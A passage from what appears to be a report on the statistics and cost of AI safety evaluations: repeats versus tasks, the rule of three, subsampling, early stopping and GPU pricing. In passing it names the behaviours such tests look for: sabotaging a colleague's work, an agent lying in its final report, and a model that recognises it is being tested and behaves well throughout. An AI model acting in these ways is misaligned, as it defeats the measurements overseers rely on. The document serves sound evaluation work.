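A cheaper compromise is to continue only some of the unfinished attempts. In the same example, 76 of 100 attempts are still unsolved at 10 million tokens. Continuing a random 19 of them to 50 million would cost about $280 and bring the total to about $630, 57% less than the $1,474 total for continuing all 76. On average, 2 of the 19 would succeed, which suggests 8 successes among all 76. The estimate would be imprecise, since 1 or 4 successes would also be unsurprising, but the tester would at least learn whether the model can still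 succeed at that length.

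## How many tasks and repeats a result needs

A token limit caps the cost of one attempt, and the total cost grows in proportion to the number of attempts. A tester who can afford 500 attempts could try 500 tasks once each or 100 tasks five times each. Both cost about the same, but trying 500 tasks once usually gives a much more precise score.

### The error in an average score

A score is uncertain for two reasons. The benchmark contains only some of the tasks that the tester could have used, and an agent may fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, combines the two:

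Variance of the average score = (between-task variance + within-task variance / attempts per task) / number of tasks

Between-task variance measures how much the agent's success rate differs across tasks, and within-task variance measures how much its result changes when it repeats the same task. Both contribute to the variance of the score. The standard error is the square root of that variance, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

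The table uses a between-task variance of 0.15 and a within-task variance of 0.10. It prices each attempt at $1.13, the cost of the earlier 60-step agent with caching.

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Total attempts | Cost | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | $113 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | $565 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | $5,650 | 3.9 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | $565 | 2.2 |
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | $2,825 | 1.8 |

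Repeats reduce only the within-task part of the error, so with 100 tasks the standard error never falls below 3.9 points, however much the tester spends on repeats.

The assumed within-task variance is realistic. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and settings ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, which implies a within-task variance of about 0.11. The variation remained even when the models were set to always choose the most likely next token, because tiny numerical differences still changed a word early in the attempt, and everything after it could then differ.

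Other measurements also support using more tasks rather than more repeats. In an experiment in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), differences between test items explained about 80% of the variance. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the best split of the same budget. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that eight attempts per task would raise the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) from $40,000 to $320,000. With the variances above, the extra $280,000 would reduce the standard error of each average score by only 19%.

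Comparing two models takes more data than most agent benchmarks have. Giving both models the same tasks and comparing their results on each one helps, because a task that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. Even so, in Miller's example a tester needs about 970 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

Repeated runs can show whether two agents differ on one fixed set of tasks, but not whether the difference holds on other tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs per agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36. At $1.13 per attempt, those runs would cost about $5,100 and $20,300 per agent.

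### Tasks that resemble one another

The formula assumes the tasks are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related tasks, such as several questions about one passage or several faults in one program. An agent that understands the program may solve all of its tasks, so a fifth task on that program adds less information than an unrelated task.

Miller found that allowing for such groups made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Those questions are therefore worth only about 1,000 independent ones. Survey statisticians calculate the loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

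Design effect = 1 + (tasks per group − 1) × correlation within groups

If 100 tasks are split evenly among ten programs and the correlation within a program is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the tasks give about as much information as 53 independent ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) tested whether pilot results can predict the design effect. For a typical agent on SWE-bench Verified, the prediction was within a few percent of the measured value when the tasks came from at least two programs. A tester choosing 100 tasks from a larger set should therefore take a few from each source.

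### When repeats are worth buying

If each task is attempted only once, an agent that always solves the same third of the tasks will get about the same average score as one that solves every task a third of the time. One agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' tests solved 34.4% of tasks on average. It solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. The higher figure matters more if an attacker can keep trying, and the lower one if a company relies on the agent.

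Repeats also help classify individual prompts. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared small samples with the majority verdict from 20 responses by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. One response matched the majority 92.5% of the time, and three responses matched it 95%. The majority is a lenient standard for safety, though, because a prompt that produces a harmful answer 8 times in 20 still counts as safe.

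Another reason to repeat tasks is that new ones are expensive to write. For a fixed budget, the number of attempts per task that minimizes the variance is

Best number of attempts = √(within-task variance / between-task variance × cost of a new task / cost of an attempt)

Tasks in STAGE-Claw, the benchmark of personal-assistant work, cost up to $40 each to build. At $40 per task and $1.13 per attempt, the best number of attempts per task is about five. If the tester uses the tasks on ten models, the building cost falls to $4 per task for each model, and the best number is between one and two. With a large existing benchmark whose tasks are free, the best number is one until the tester runs out of tasks.

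METR makes about 1,000 attempts in all, six at each task, so it uses roughly 170 tasks. With the variances in the table, the standard error would be 3.9 points with one attempt at each task, 3.2 with six, and 1.6 with one attempt at each of 1,000 different tasks. These figures are only a rough guide, because METR fits a curve of success against task length rather than simply averaging scores. Adding tasks is also expensive, because skilled people have to time most of them.

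In METR's tests, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Later attempts therefore gave the same result as the first on about two-thirds of these tasks. If the agent solved each mixed task half the time, the variance was 0.17 between tasks and 0.08 within tasks.

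More attempts at existing tasks cannot make up for missing ones. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task set. It also does not report the length of task that an agent completes 99% of the time, because measuring this accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

A tester who already has a large benchmark may benefit from repeating only some of its tasks. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had a budget of 1,100 outputs for 880 coding tasks. They ran every task once and a random 220 of them a second time. The second attempts show how often results change, and the method allows a narrower confidence interval when changes are rare. The interval was narrower than with random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. It covers only the planned attempts on those 880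 tasks, so it does not indicate how the model would do on new ones.

### Ruling out rare behaviour

Some safety tests ask whether a model ever does something, such as sabotaging a colleague's work. If the behaviour occurs in a share p of attempts, the chance of seeing none in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

95% upper bound on the rate ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces its use in medicine, where doctors need an upper bound on the risk of a complication that no patient has yet had. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attempts with no cases. The next table shows what this would cost, based on the costs per attempt from earlier sections.

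| Kind of attempt | Cost of one | Rule out 1 in 100 | Rule out 1 in 1,000 | Rule out 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | $0.022 | $7 | $66 | $66,000 |
| 20-turn behavioural audit | $0.65 | $195 | $1,950 | $1.95 million |
| 60-step agent | $1.13 | $339 | $3,390 | $3.39 million |
| Cyber task with a 50-million-token limit | $10 | $3,000 | $30,000 | $30 million |
| Agent that trains a model for eight hours | $33.05 | $9,915 | $99,150 | $99 million |
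| Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 | $50,400 | $504,000 | $504 million |

The last column is relevant because unsafe outputs from a well-trained model may be as rare as one in a million, according to *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025). At that rate, a billion requests would still produce about 1,000 unsafe outputs.

These are minimum costs. If one case appears, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 4,700 attempts to rule out the same rate. A model with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, would still fail a 3,000-attempt test 78% of the time because at least one case would appear.

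The attempts also have to be independent and resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real prompts always trigger the behaviour, and a tester reaches 3,000 attempts by running 100 prompts 30 times each. There is a 37% chance that the 100 prompts include none of these, and the repeats don't reduce it. Running 3,000 different prompts is better for detecting rare behaviour, as it is for estimating average scores.

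Published results of zero are often hard to interpret for this reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined reports of zero or near-zero results from several AI developers. OpenAI's example came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic's counted tasks that the model had tried 30 times each. Neither number can directly replace n in the formula. A reported 0% with no count gives no bound, and it may not be an exact zero, since a rate of 4 in 1,000 also rounds to 0%.

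*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that a model that recognizes it is being tested may adopt one policy for the whole evaluation. Three thousand attempts would then all reflect the same choice to behave well, and buying more would add little information about what the model does elsewhere.

### Testing on fewer tasks

Several methods try to get the same information from fewer tasks. Many use item response theory, which comes from the design of school and aptitude tests. In a simple version,

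Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

A task gives the most information about a model's ability when the model's chance of solving it, p, is near 50%, because the information is proportional to p(1 − p). A task the model solves 90% of the time gives 36% as much information as one it solves half the time. A task that all models solve, or that no model solves, gives almost no information.

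Benchmarks made up of questions can be run with far less compute and give nearly the same results. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that tinyBenchmarks used item response theory to cut MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. At 2.2 cents per question, the cost would fall from $308 to $2.20. Flash-HELM, a method for the HELM collection, first tests every model with little compute, then uses more only on the best ones. The same article reports that HELM could produce nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less compute.

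Much of the saving was possible because these sets were larger than necessary. A random 100 questions would give an average error of up to about 4 points, and a random 400 up to about 2 points. If the 2% for tinyBenchmarks is also an average error in points, its selection method needed about a quarter as many questions as random selection, and the rest of the saving came from the size of MMLU. The agent benchmarks in HAL have only 33 to 307 tasks, so they have much less to cut.

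For agents, Ndzomga suggests keeping only tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier agents' attempts solved. This removed 44 to 70% of the tasks, making the benchmarks 1.8 to 3.3 times smaller (the Hugging Face article gives the saving as 2 to 3.5 times). On the six HAL benchmarks with cost data, it would save about $447 of the median $723 cost per agent. That estimate assumes that all tasks in a benchmark cost the same, but the hardest tasks usually cost more, so dropping them should save more. For the same reason, predicting the cost of a full run from the mid-difficulty tasks gives an underestimate, by 20% on HAL's software benchmark, according to Srinivasan and Menzies.

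The smaller sets largely preserved the order of the agents, with an average rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. They predicted scores less reliably. Across several selection methods, the best predictions explained 90% of the variation in full scores when the test left out one agent at a time, but only 65% when it left out every agent that used a particular scaffold. The method needs full results from at least five to ten earlier agents. It failed on SciCode, where only four of the 65 tasks were in the middle range.

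A new benchmark has no earlier results to guide the choice of tasks. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to choose them from their descriptions alone. One method groups tasks by features such as type, source and length, then takes one from each group in turn. With GPT-5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, running 100 of the 500 tasks reduced the cost from $225 to $47, and the score differed from the full score by 0.8 points. That accuracy may be partly luck, because a random 100 tasks would come as close about one time in six. But the method had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks, so it seems a sensible default.

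### Stopping attempts early

Another way to save money is to stop an attempt once its result looks clear. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained two small prediction programs on the records of earlier agents. After every step, one estimates the chance that the attempt will succeed and the other the chance that it will fail, using signs such as repeated commands, error messages and how recently the agent edited a file. If either estimate passes a set threshold, the attempt ends and the prediction becomes its score.

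At the recommended settings, this method saved 13 to 26% of the steps on three benchmarks and changed agents' scores by one to two points on average. It saved more of the input tokens, 29 to 44%, because agents have the longest record to reread in the last steps of an attempt. One pass of SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935 with three leading models in June 2026, so the method would save roughly $200 to $300. A lower threshold saved 63% of the steps on that benchmark but raised the average error to 4.1 points.

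Early stopping lowered the scores of all three top agents that Shi and colleagues list for each benchmark, by 0.2 to 4.6 points. On TerminalBench, up to about one in ten of the attempts that the program stopped as failures would have succeeded. Shi and colleagues recommend early stopping for comparing versions during development, but say that final scores should come from complete attempts.

### Spending the budget as results arrive

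A tester choosing among many agents can stop paying to test the poor ones. In successive halving, every agent first gets the same small budget. The tester drops the half with the lowest scores, gives the rest more tasks, and repeats until one agent remains.

Srinivasan and Menzies simulated successive halving with results from HAL. Running all 34 agents on 48 software tasks cost about $5,400. Successive halving needed $354, or 6.6% as much, to choose an acceptable agent 80% of the time. An agent was acceptable if it stayed within a set running cost and its score was not significantly different from that of the best agent within that limit. The simulation assumed that the tester knew the cost of each attempt in advance. Under that assumption, the method was cheapest or tied for cheapest on all seven benchmarks, but without it, the method was cheapest on four.

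This target is easy to meet on a small benchmark, because a standard significance test can separate two agents only if they differ on at least six tasks, all in favour of the same agent. With 48 tasks, that is a gap of 12.5 percentage points. On SciCode, no two agents differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons, so any agent within the cost limit counted as acceptable. Even with a quarter of the full budget, the method found the exact best agent on the software benchmark only 60.5% of the time.

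Safety testers could use successive halving to choose a scaffold without paying for a full test of each one. They would then need to measure the chosen agent on fresh tasks, because the highest score in a comparison is usually partly due to luck.

### When a correct ranking is not enough

A safety test often checks whether a model's score crosses a fixed threshold. A smaller version of a benchmark can rank every model correctly and still put one on the wrong side of that threshold. Suppose three models score 20%, 40% and 60% on the full benchmark, and 35%, 50% and 65% on the smaller version. The ranking is the same, but the second model crosses a 45% threshold only on the smaller version. Ndzomga considers the mid-difficulty filter unsuitable for claims about absolute ability.

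The filter also removes the tasks that matter most for detecting new dangerous abilities. A filter based on GPT-5.6 Sol's results would have dropped Zero Energy, the cyber range that GPT-6.2 Astra then solved on every attempt. Early stopping has a similar weakness. In AISI's cyber tests, some runs succeeded late, and a stopping program trained on weaker agents might well have classified them as failures and ended them early.

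Testing whether a model scores above or below a threshold can be cheaper when its score is far from that threshold, because the test needs fewer tasks. With one attempt per task and a score near 50%, the 95% interval excludes the threshold once there are about 0.25 × (1.96 / distance)² independent tasks, where distance is the gap between the score and the threshold, written as a fraction.

| Distance from the threshold | Tasks needed | Cost at $1.13 per attempt |
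|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 24 | $27 |
| 10 points | 96 | $108 |
| 5 points | 384 | $434 |
| 2 points | 2,401 | $2,713 |

A tester can start with a random sample of tasks and run more only if the result is close to the threshold. Checking an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every task and stopping as soon as it excludes the threshold would give a wrong answer more than 5% of the time, so the tester needs an interval designed for repeated checks. Most agent benchmarks have too few tasks to reliably detect a 5-point gap.

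For rare behaviour, these shortcuts help even less. If earlier models misbehaved in one attempt in 1,000, probably no scenario falls in the 30 to 70% range, so the mid-difficulty filter has nothing to select. Stopping early is risky because the behaviour may come at the end, for instance when an agent lies in its final report. Cheng and colleagues prove that when the deciding event can come at the last step, no method of choosing which attempts to continue can replace running attempts to the end. Stopping after the behaviour has appeared is safe if the test only measures whether it occurs.

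Testing scenarios that look risky can make an unsafe behaviour cheaper to find. Asgari and colleagues had a language model rate the difficulty of SWE-bench Verified tasks. An agent failed 53.0% of the fifth rated hardest, compared with 27.4% of a random sample. If similar ratings doubled the rate of an unsafe behaviour from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, the first case would take an average of 500 attempts to find instead of 1,000, saving $565 at $1.13 per attempt. But if no case appears, the 3/n bound applies only to scenarios chosen this way. Extending it to ordinary use means assuming that the chosen scenarios are at least as risky, which finding no cases cannot confirm.

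## Compute prices against test design: which moves the bill more

In October 2026 the most expensive seller charged seven times as much for an H100 as the cheapest, and one-year rents had risen by more than a third the winter before. This suggests that the cloud market decides which safety tests a small organisation can afford. That conclusion rests on four assumptions:

- Testers pay for chips, or pay token prices that follow chip prices.
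- They cannot avoid the expensive sellers.
- Price differences are large compared with the differences that come from test design.
- A tester cannot shrink the test without losing the answer.

Each is true of some tests, but all four hold together only for a fairly small group.

### Three tests costed several ways

The table shows hypothetical bills calculated from the prices and quantities given earlier. In the first test, an agent trains models on its own GPUs. It has seven eight-hour tasks, each using six H100s, for a total of 336 GPU-hours, the upper estimate for RE-Bench. The second test runs AISI's 71 narrow cyber tasks through an API at $10 an attempt. The third runs Kimi K2.6 on rented H200s for the 200 attempts described earlier, which use 410 million tokens in total.

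| Test | Price or design | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 336 GPU-hours in the sandbox | $2.35, one-year contract | $790 |
| | $5.97, AWS prepaid block | $2,006 |
| | $11.06, Google on-demand | $3,716 |
| 71 tasks through an API | One attempt per task | $710 |
| | Five attempts per task | $3,550 |
| Open-weight model on H200s at $3.15 | 32 requests at once | $362 |
| | 4 requests at once | $934 |
| Open-weight model on H200s at $6.88 | 32 requests at once | $791 |
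| | 4 requests at once | $2,041 |

The choice of contract changes the cost of the first test by a factor of 4.7, about as much as going from one attempt to five changes the second. But the first test also uses tokens. With the roughly $860 inferred earlier for RE-Bench, the total runs from $1,650 to $4,576, a factor of 2.8. In general, if rent makes up a share s of the bill and is multiplied by r,

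Change in the bill = 1 + s(r − 1)

GPUs are only 4% of the bill for PaperBench, so the same 4.7-fold difference in rent would raise the total by only 15%. The GPU share, s, is zero for a test run through an API.

The $790 is also hard to get, because it requires a one-year contract and enough other work to fill the year.

For the open-weight model, keeping the chips busy affects the bill more than the rental price does. This comparison uses two H200 prices, one implied by Ornn's index in late April and the other a doubtful reading from late November. A tester who keeps 32 requests running at the higher price pays less than one who runs four at a time at the lower price.

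### Do chip rents reach the tester?

Most tests of leading models go through an API, and token prices have not followed GPU rents. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices fell during 2026 while rents rose, and attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. The average token price fell 39% in a single month while GPU rents rose, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026).

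That average is weighted by use, so it also falls when customers switch to cheaper models. A tester who must assess a particular model may have seen no price cut. The low prices also may not last. Phillips argues that AI costs more to provide than companies can charge for it, and that the gap is growing. If so, developers could still pass higher compute rents on to API customers, but with a delay.

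The assumption does hold for tests that need GPUs in the sandbox and for open-weight models that the tester hosts.

### Can testers avoid the expensive sellers?

A tester who is free to choose can usually avoid the highest prices. If the 336-hour test runs one task at a time on an eight-chip machine, it takes 56 hours, and the tester pays for 448 GPU-hours. That costs $1,788 at Lambda's October price and $4,955 at Google's. AWS sells blocks in whole days, so the tester would have to book three days and pay $3,439, rather than the $2,006 in the table.

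Some testers are less free to choose a cloud provider. A government institute may be approved to use only one, and a university may already have a contract with a hyperscaler. During a shortage like the one in early 2026, all testers have less choice.

### How much each factor can change the bill

The choice of model can change the bill more than anything else. *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 676 Mac tasks, such as editing documents and organising email. In a scaffold called OpenClaw, the average task cost $1.35 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.02 with the open-weight Qwen3VL-32B, so one pass through all the tasks would cost about $913 with Opus and $14 with Qwen. Opus solved 73.7% of the tasks and Qwen 33.7%. A safety tester with a question about Opus cannot save money by testing Qwen instead, because the results would not answer the question.

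Earlier comparisons suggested that the choice of scaffold changes the cost by a factor of up to about four, and two further comparisons are consistent with this. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared format and collection of evaluation results, includes a benchmark on which GPT-5.4 cost $111 in one scaffold, $166 in another and $342 in a third. The two cheaper scaffolds both scored 45.1%, and the most expensive scored 36.6%. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), where token prices were the same for every configuration, Claude Code used 2.8 times as many tokens as OpenCode, after adjusting for how the seller bills them.

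*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) found a much wider range. The study tested seven scaffolds on the same short job, which included changing a file in an online code repository and asking for the change to be accepted. The median successful run used 14,660 input tokens in the leanest scaffold and 288,808 in the heaviest, about 20 times as many.

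Much of this is probably because the job was short. With no outside tool server attached, Claude Code starts with about 22,000 tokens of tool descriptions and other material, which is more than the leanest scaffold used for the entire job. That fixed overhead matters less on a task of several million tokens, especially with caching. The runs also cost little, from about 1 cent to 33 cents each, and the mix of models differed between scaffolds. A factor of four still seems a sensible allowance for long tasks.

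| Factor | Comparison | Highest cost divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Seller and contract | One H100-hour, from $2.35 to $11.06 | 4.7, for the GPU part of the bill |
| Model | Mac tasks in OpenClaw, from Fu and colleagues | about 70 |
| Model | Three leading models on five benchmarks, from Shi and colleagues | 1.3 to 11 |
| Scaffold | Mac tasks with the same model, from Fu and colleagues | 1.4 to 2.5 |
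| Scaffold | One short job, from Alier Forment and colleagues | 20, in input tokens |
| Token limit | From 10 million to 50 million, in the earlier cost-per-success example | 4.3 |
| Repeats | From one attempt per task to five | 5 |

These factors multiply, so together they can raise the cost of a test far more than any choice of H100 seller. With a scaffold that doubles token use, a limit that multiplies the cost by 4.3, and five attempts instead of one, a $1,000 test would cost $43,000.

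However, a test rarely uses extreme values for every setting at once. Raising the token limit adds no cost for attempts that finish early, and testers who raise it often run fewer repeats.

The factors also depend on one another, mainly because token use varies by model. Moving from a basic scaffold to OpenClaw raised the cost of a Mac task from $0.98 to $1.35 with Claude Opus 4.6, but lowered it from $0.49 to $0.27 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Applying Claude's 38% increase to Gemini would have predicted $0.68, two and a half times the actual cost. The cost difference between models also depends on the benchmark. Shi and colleagues list one pass of GAIA, the set of research questions, at $1,305 with Claude 5 and $122 with GPT-5.5. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 5 was slightly cheaper, at $715 compared with $760.

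A small trial is a safer way to estimate cost than multiplying published ratios, since repeated runs of one setup tend to cost about the same. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, the standard deviation of token cost over three runs was between 0.9% and 17.6% of the average.

When a test runs through an API, its design clearly affects the cost more than GPU rental prices do. When the tester rents GPUs directly, the two effects are closer in size. Switching from Google's on-demand price to a cheap contract changes the GPU cost about as much as switching from five attempts to one.

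### What a smaller test loses

When prices are high, testers can't always cut the test design without harm. To measure what is lost when the spending limit falls, Kassianik and colleagues made three attempts at each of 39 security challenges with a limit of $2.10 per attempt, then worked out from the records which attempts would have succeeded within $0.80.

| Model | Success with the full budget | Success within $0.80 | Loss, points |
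|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 55.6% | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.3% | 76.1% | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.0% | 91.5% | 2.6 |

The lower limit would have cut the cost of testing V4 Flash from $48.88 to $30.43, but the test would have missed about a tenth of the challenges the model could solve. GPT-5.5 would have solved nearly as many challenges under the lower limit, though a tester could not have known that in advance.

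The result was different for defensive work, where agents investigated a recorded attack. Raising V4 Flash's limit from $2.10 to $4.20 increased its score from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

Repeated runs are easier to cut because they add little precision to an average score, but a test for rare behaviour still needs all of its attempts.

Account permissions sometimes affect an evaluation more than compute prices do. In Kassianik and colleagues' first test of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost $1.55, the model refused in 106 of 117 attempts and scored 9.4%. Cheaper computing would not have corrected that result. After OpenAI verified the account, the model scored 87.2%. The second test took place on a different date, and the developer's system may also have changed, so verification may not explain the whole increase.

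The argument that cloud prices determine which tests are affordable is therefore strongest for a tester who needs GPUs in the sandbox or hosts a large open-weight model, cannot choose among cloud providers, and has already cut the test as far as its purpose allows.

### When prices move after the budget is set

Price changes over time are a separate risk from price differences between sellers. A tester can compare sellers before buying, but usually has to set a budget months before knowing the rental price. If that price rises by a fraction g, a fixed budget buys 1/(1 + g) of the planned hours, so a 120% rise leaves about 45% of them.

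A tester with $10,000 for GPU time at $2.35 an hour can buy 4,255 hours, enough for 12 passes of the 336-hour test. If the price rises 120% to $5.17, the same money buys 1,934 hours, enough for five passes. A rise that large is severe but plausible, since Ornn's B200 index rose 114% in spring 2026. That increase would have left the tester with 47% of the planned hours, and the 38% rise in one-year H100 rents would have left 72%.

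GPU rents can also fall. Around the end of November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of chips, although published H100 indexes were still rising that month. Token prices have recently fallen while GPU rents rose. If a tester's own token prices fell by the 39% that EconoTimes reports, the same money would buy 64% more tokens.

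A tester can respond to this risk in several ways:

| Response | Effect on the bill | Main drawback | With only days left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a one-year contract | Fixes a low rent | The tester pays for idle hours | Useful only if already signed |
| Book a prepaid block | Fixes the rent up to eight weeks ahead | The block ends on time, finished or not | Works if a block is free |
| Wait for lower rents | Saves money only if rents fall | The result comes late | Not possible |
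| Use spot machines | Often about half price, before interruptions | An interruption destroys a sandbox that has its own GPUs | Risky for long attempts |
| Shrink the test | Saves roughly in proportion to the attempts removed | Less precise, or blind to rare or late events | Always possible |

A contract at $2.35 is cheaper than Lambda's October price of $3.99 only if the tester uses the chips more than 59% of the time. Shorter contracts may save much less. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares large deals for data-centre capacity. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months earned about $40 million per megawatt per year, while five-year contracts at other companies earned between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. These deals cover different equipment and are far larger than any evaluation, so they indicate only that most of the discount goes to buyers who commit for years.

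For a tester with occasional work who knows the date of the test, a prepaid block is probably the most practical protection.

### Testing in the days before a release

A tester who gets access to a model a few days before its release cannot wait for prices to fall, so availability matters more than price. The 336-hour test takes 56 hours on one eight-chip machine, or eight hours on seven. Both use 448 GPU-hours, so finishing sooner need not cost more. Paying Google's price instead of Lambda's adds about $3,170. That is a large increase for a small tester, but it may be worth paying to get a result before the release.

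Renting more machines cannot speed up some attempts. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours on the Zero Energy cyber range, so an attempt started two days before a deadline may well not finish in time.

If the tester runs every task once, in random order, before starting repeats, the test gives a usable score even if time runs out. A tester who has to cut something should usually drop repeats first and then a random share of the tasks. If the purpose is to find the most a model can do, the tester should lower the token limit last.

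### Reporting costs so that others can reprice them

Kapoor and colleagues found that comparing agents by tokens gives very different results from comparing them by dollars. Because prices change often, a report should give the quantities as well as the dollar total.

For tokens, the report needs at least four counts: new input, input stored in a cache, input read from a cache, and output including reasoning. For example, besides the test runs, Alier Forment and colleagues used an agent to build the testing software and analyse the results. Over eight days, the agent read 1,612 million tokens from the cache, stored 48.7 million in it and output 3.8 million. They gave no dollar cost because they had used a subscription. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, with the five-minute cache, the work would cost about $640. A reader who knew only the total input and output, and priced all the input at the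 ordinary rate, would estimate about $6,700.

The report should also list the prices used. *TraceBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents search recorded data for the causes of faults, lists each model's input, cached and output prices. Alier Forment and colleagues applied one price list, dated August 3, 2026, to every run and reported the cached share separately. Kassianik and colleagues also give the date and time of each run.

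For rented chips, the report should give:

- the GPU-hours the tester paid for, including idle time
- the chip and its version, and the number of chips in the machine
- the date, the seller, the hourly price and the type of contract
- for a self-hosted model, the number format, the software and how many requests ran at once

*AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of agent design and testing, likewise recommends reporting the chip type and the software that serves the model, because speed varies so much with both.

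A reader can then update the GPU part of the bill with a price index:

New GPU cost = GPU-hours × original price × (index now / index then)

Estimating the cost of a test requires a price index that matches the rental contract. At the one-year contract price of $1.70 an hour in October 2025, the 336-hour test cost $571. By March 2026, the cost was $790 based on SemiAnalysis' one-year series, but it would be $563 using the firm's composite index, which barely moved in those months.

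The report should also include the test's limits and failures. McFadyen and colleagues list the limits used in earlier tests but give no token, step or time limit for AISI's own 2024 tests of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without knowing those limits, a later tester cannot tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or a higher limit.

The cost of work lost to the tester's own mistakes should be listed separately. Alier Forment and colleagues first calculated that failed runs made up more than 40% of spending in one half of their study. They then traced one expensive failure to an error in a password setting. After they fixed it and repeated the run, the share fell to 12.9%.

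## Who pays for safety tests, and whether they are getting cheaper

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year among the models that offered the best value. Over the same period, the cost of running a benchmark on the newest models at the time stayed flat or rose.

### How both can be true

Gundlach and colleagues took the number of tokens Epoch AI had used in its benchmark runs and multiplied it by the cheapest token prices in archived copies of Artificial Analysis, a site that compares AI models and hosts. This gave the price of one pass for up to 93 models per benchmark, between April 2024 and autumn 2025. They then fitted an equation to each benchmark:

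log(price of a pass) = a + b × ln(score / (1 − score)) + c × time

Here c measures how fast the price changes for a given score. The table gives this as a yearly factor, so 5.3 means the price fell by a factor of 5.3 in a year, and a number below 1 means it rose. The best-value group excludes any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

| Benchmark | Best-value models | 90% interval | All models | 90% interval |
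|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 | 2.4–11.5 | 3.8 | 2.1–6.8 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3–25.9 | 7.0 | 3.7–13.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 4.7 | 0.7–32.2 | 1.6 | 0.4–6.9 |

The evidence is weakest for SWE-bench Verified, the only one of the three benchmarks that tests agents. Its best-value estimate rests on 13 prices, and the interval includes the possibility that prices did not fall. Gundlach and colleagues also made some choices that favour finding a fast fall. They always used the cheapest host, and they ignored price rises caused by cheap hosts no longer offering an old model.

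Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of the trend. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, which cuts the price of a given score by a factor of about 1.4. They attribute a further factor of about three to better algorithms. That estimate is based on the best-value open-weight models, where competition leaves hosts little room for a markup. When they included all open-weight models, the price of a given science score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, and the interval again included the possibility of no fall.

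Getting a given benchmark score becomes cheaper over time, but testing the best model does not, because testers keep moving to new models. Suppose running the science benchmark once costs $100 with this year's best model. A year later, some model will get the same score for about $19, but the tester now has to assess a new best model. That model is probably larger and reasons for longer, so a run costs $100 or more again.

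The cost of running a fixed benchmark also understates the increase, because testers replace old benchmarks with longer ones. One run of SWE-bench Verified cost $715 to $935 with three leading models in June 2026. A single attempt at one of the largest programs in MirrorCode, the benchmark in which agents rebuild existing software, cost $2,600.

### The case for paying early

Cottier argues in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that testers should not wait for prices to fall, even though waiting might save them money. Reasoning models do better when users spend more on running them, so an expensive test can reveal an ability that few people can afford yet. Since the price of that ability will soon fall, the test gives early warning of what many people will be able to do.

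The length of the warning depends on how fast prices fall:

Warning time in years = ln(cost today / cost at which many can afford it) / ln(yearly fall)

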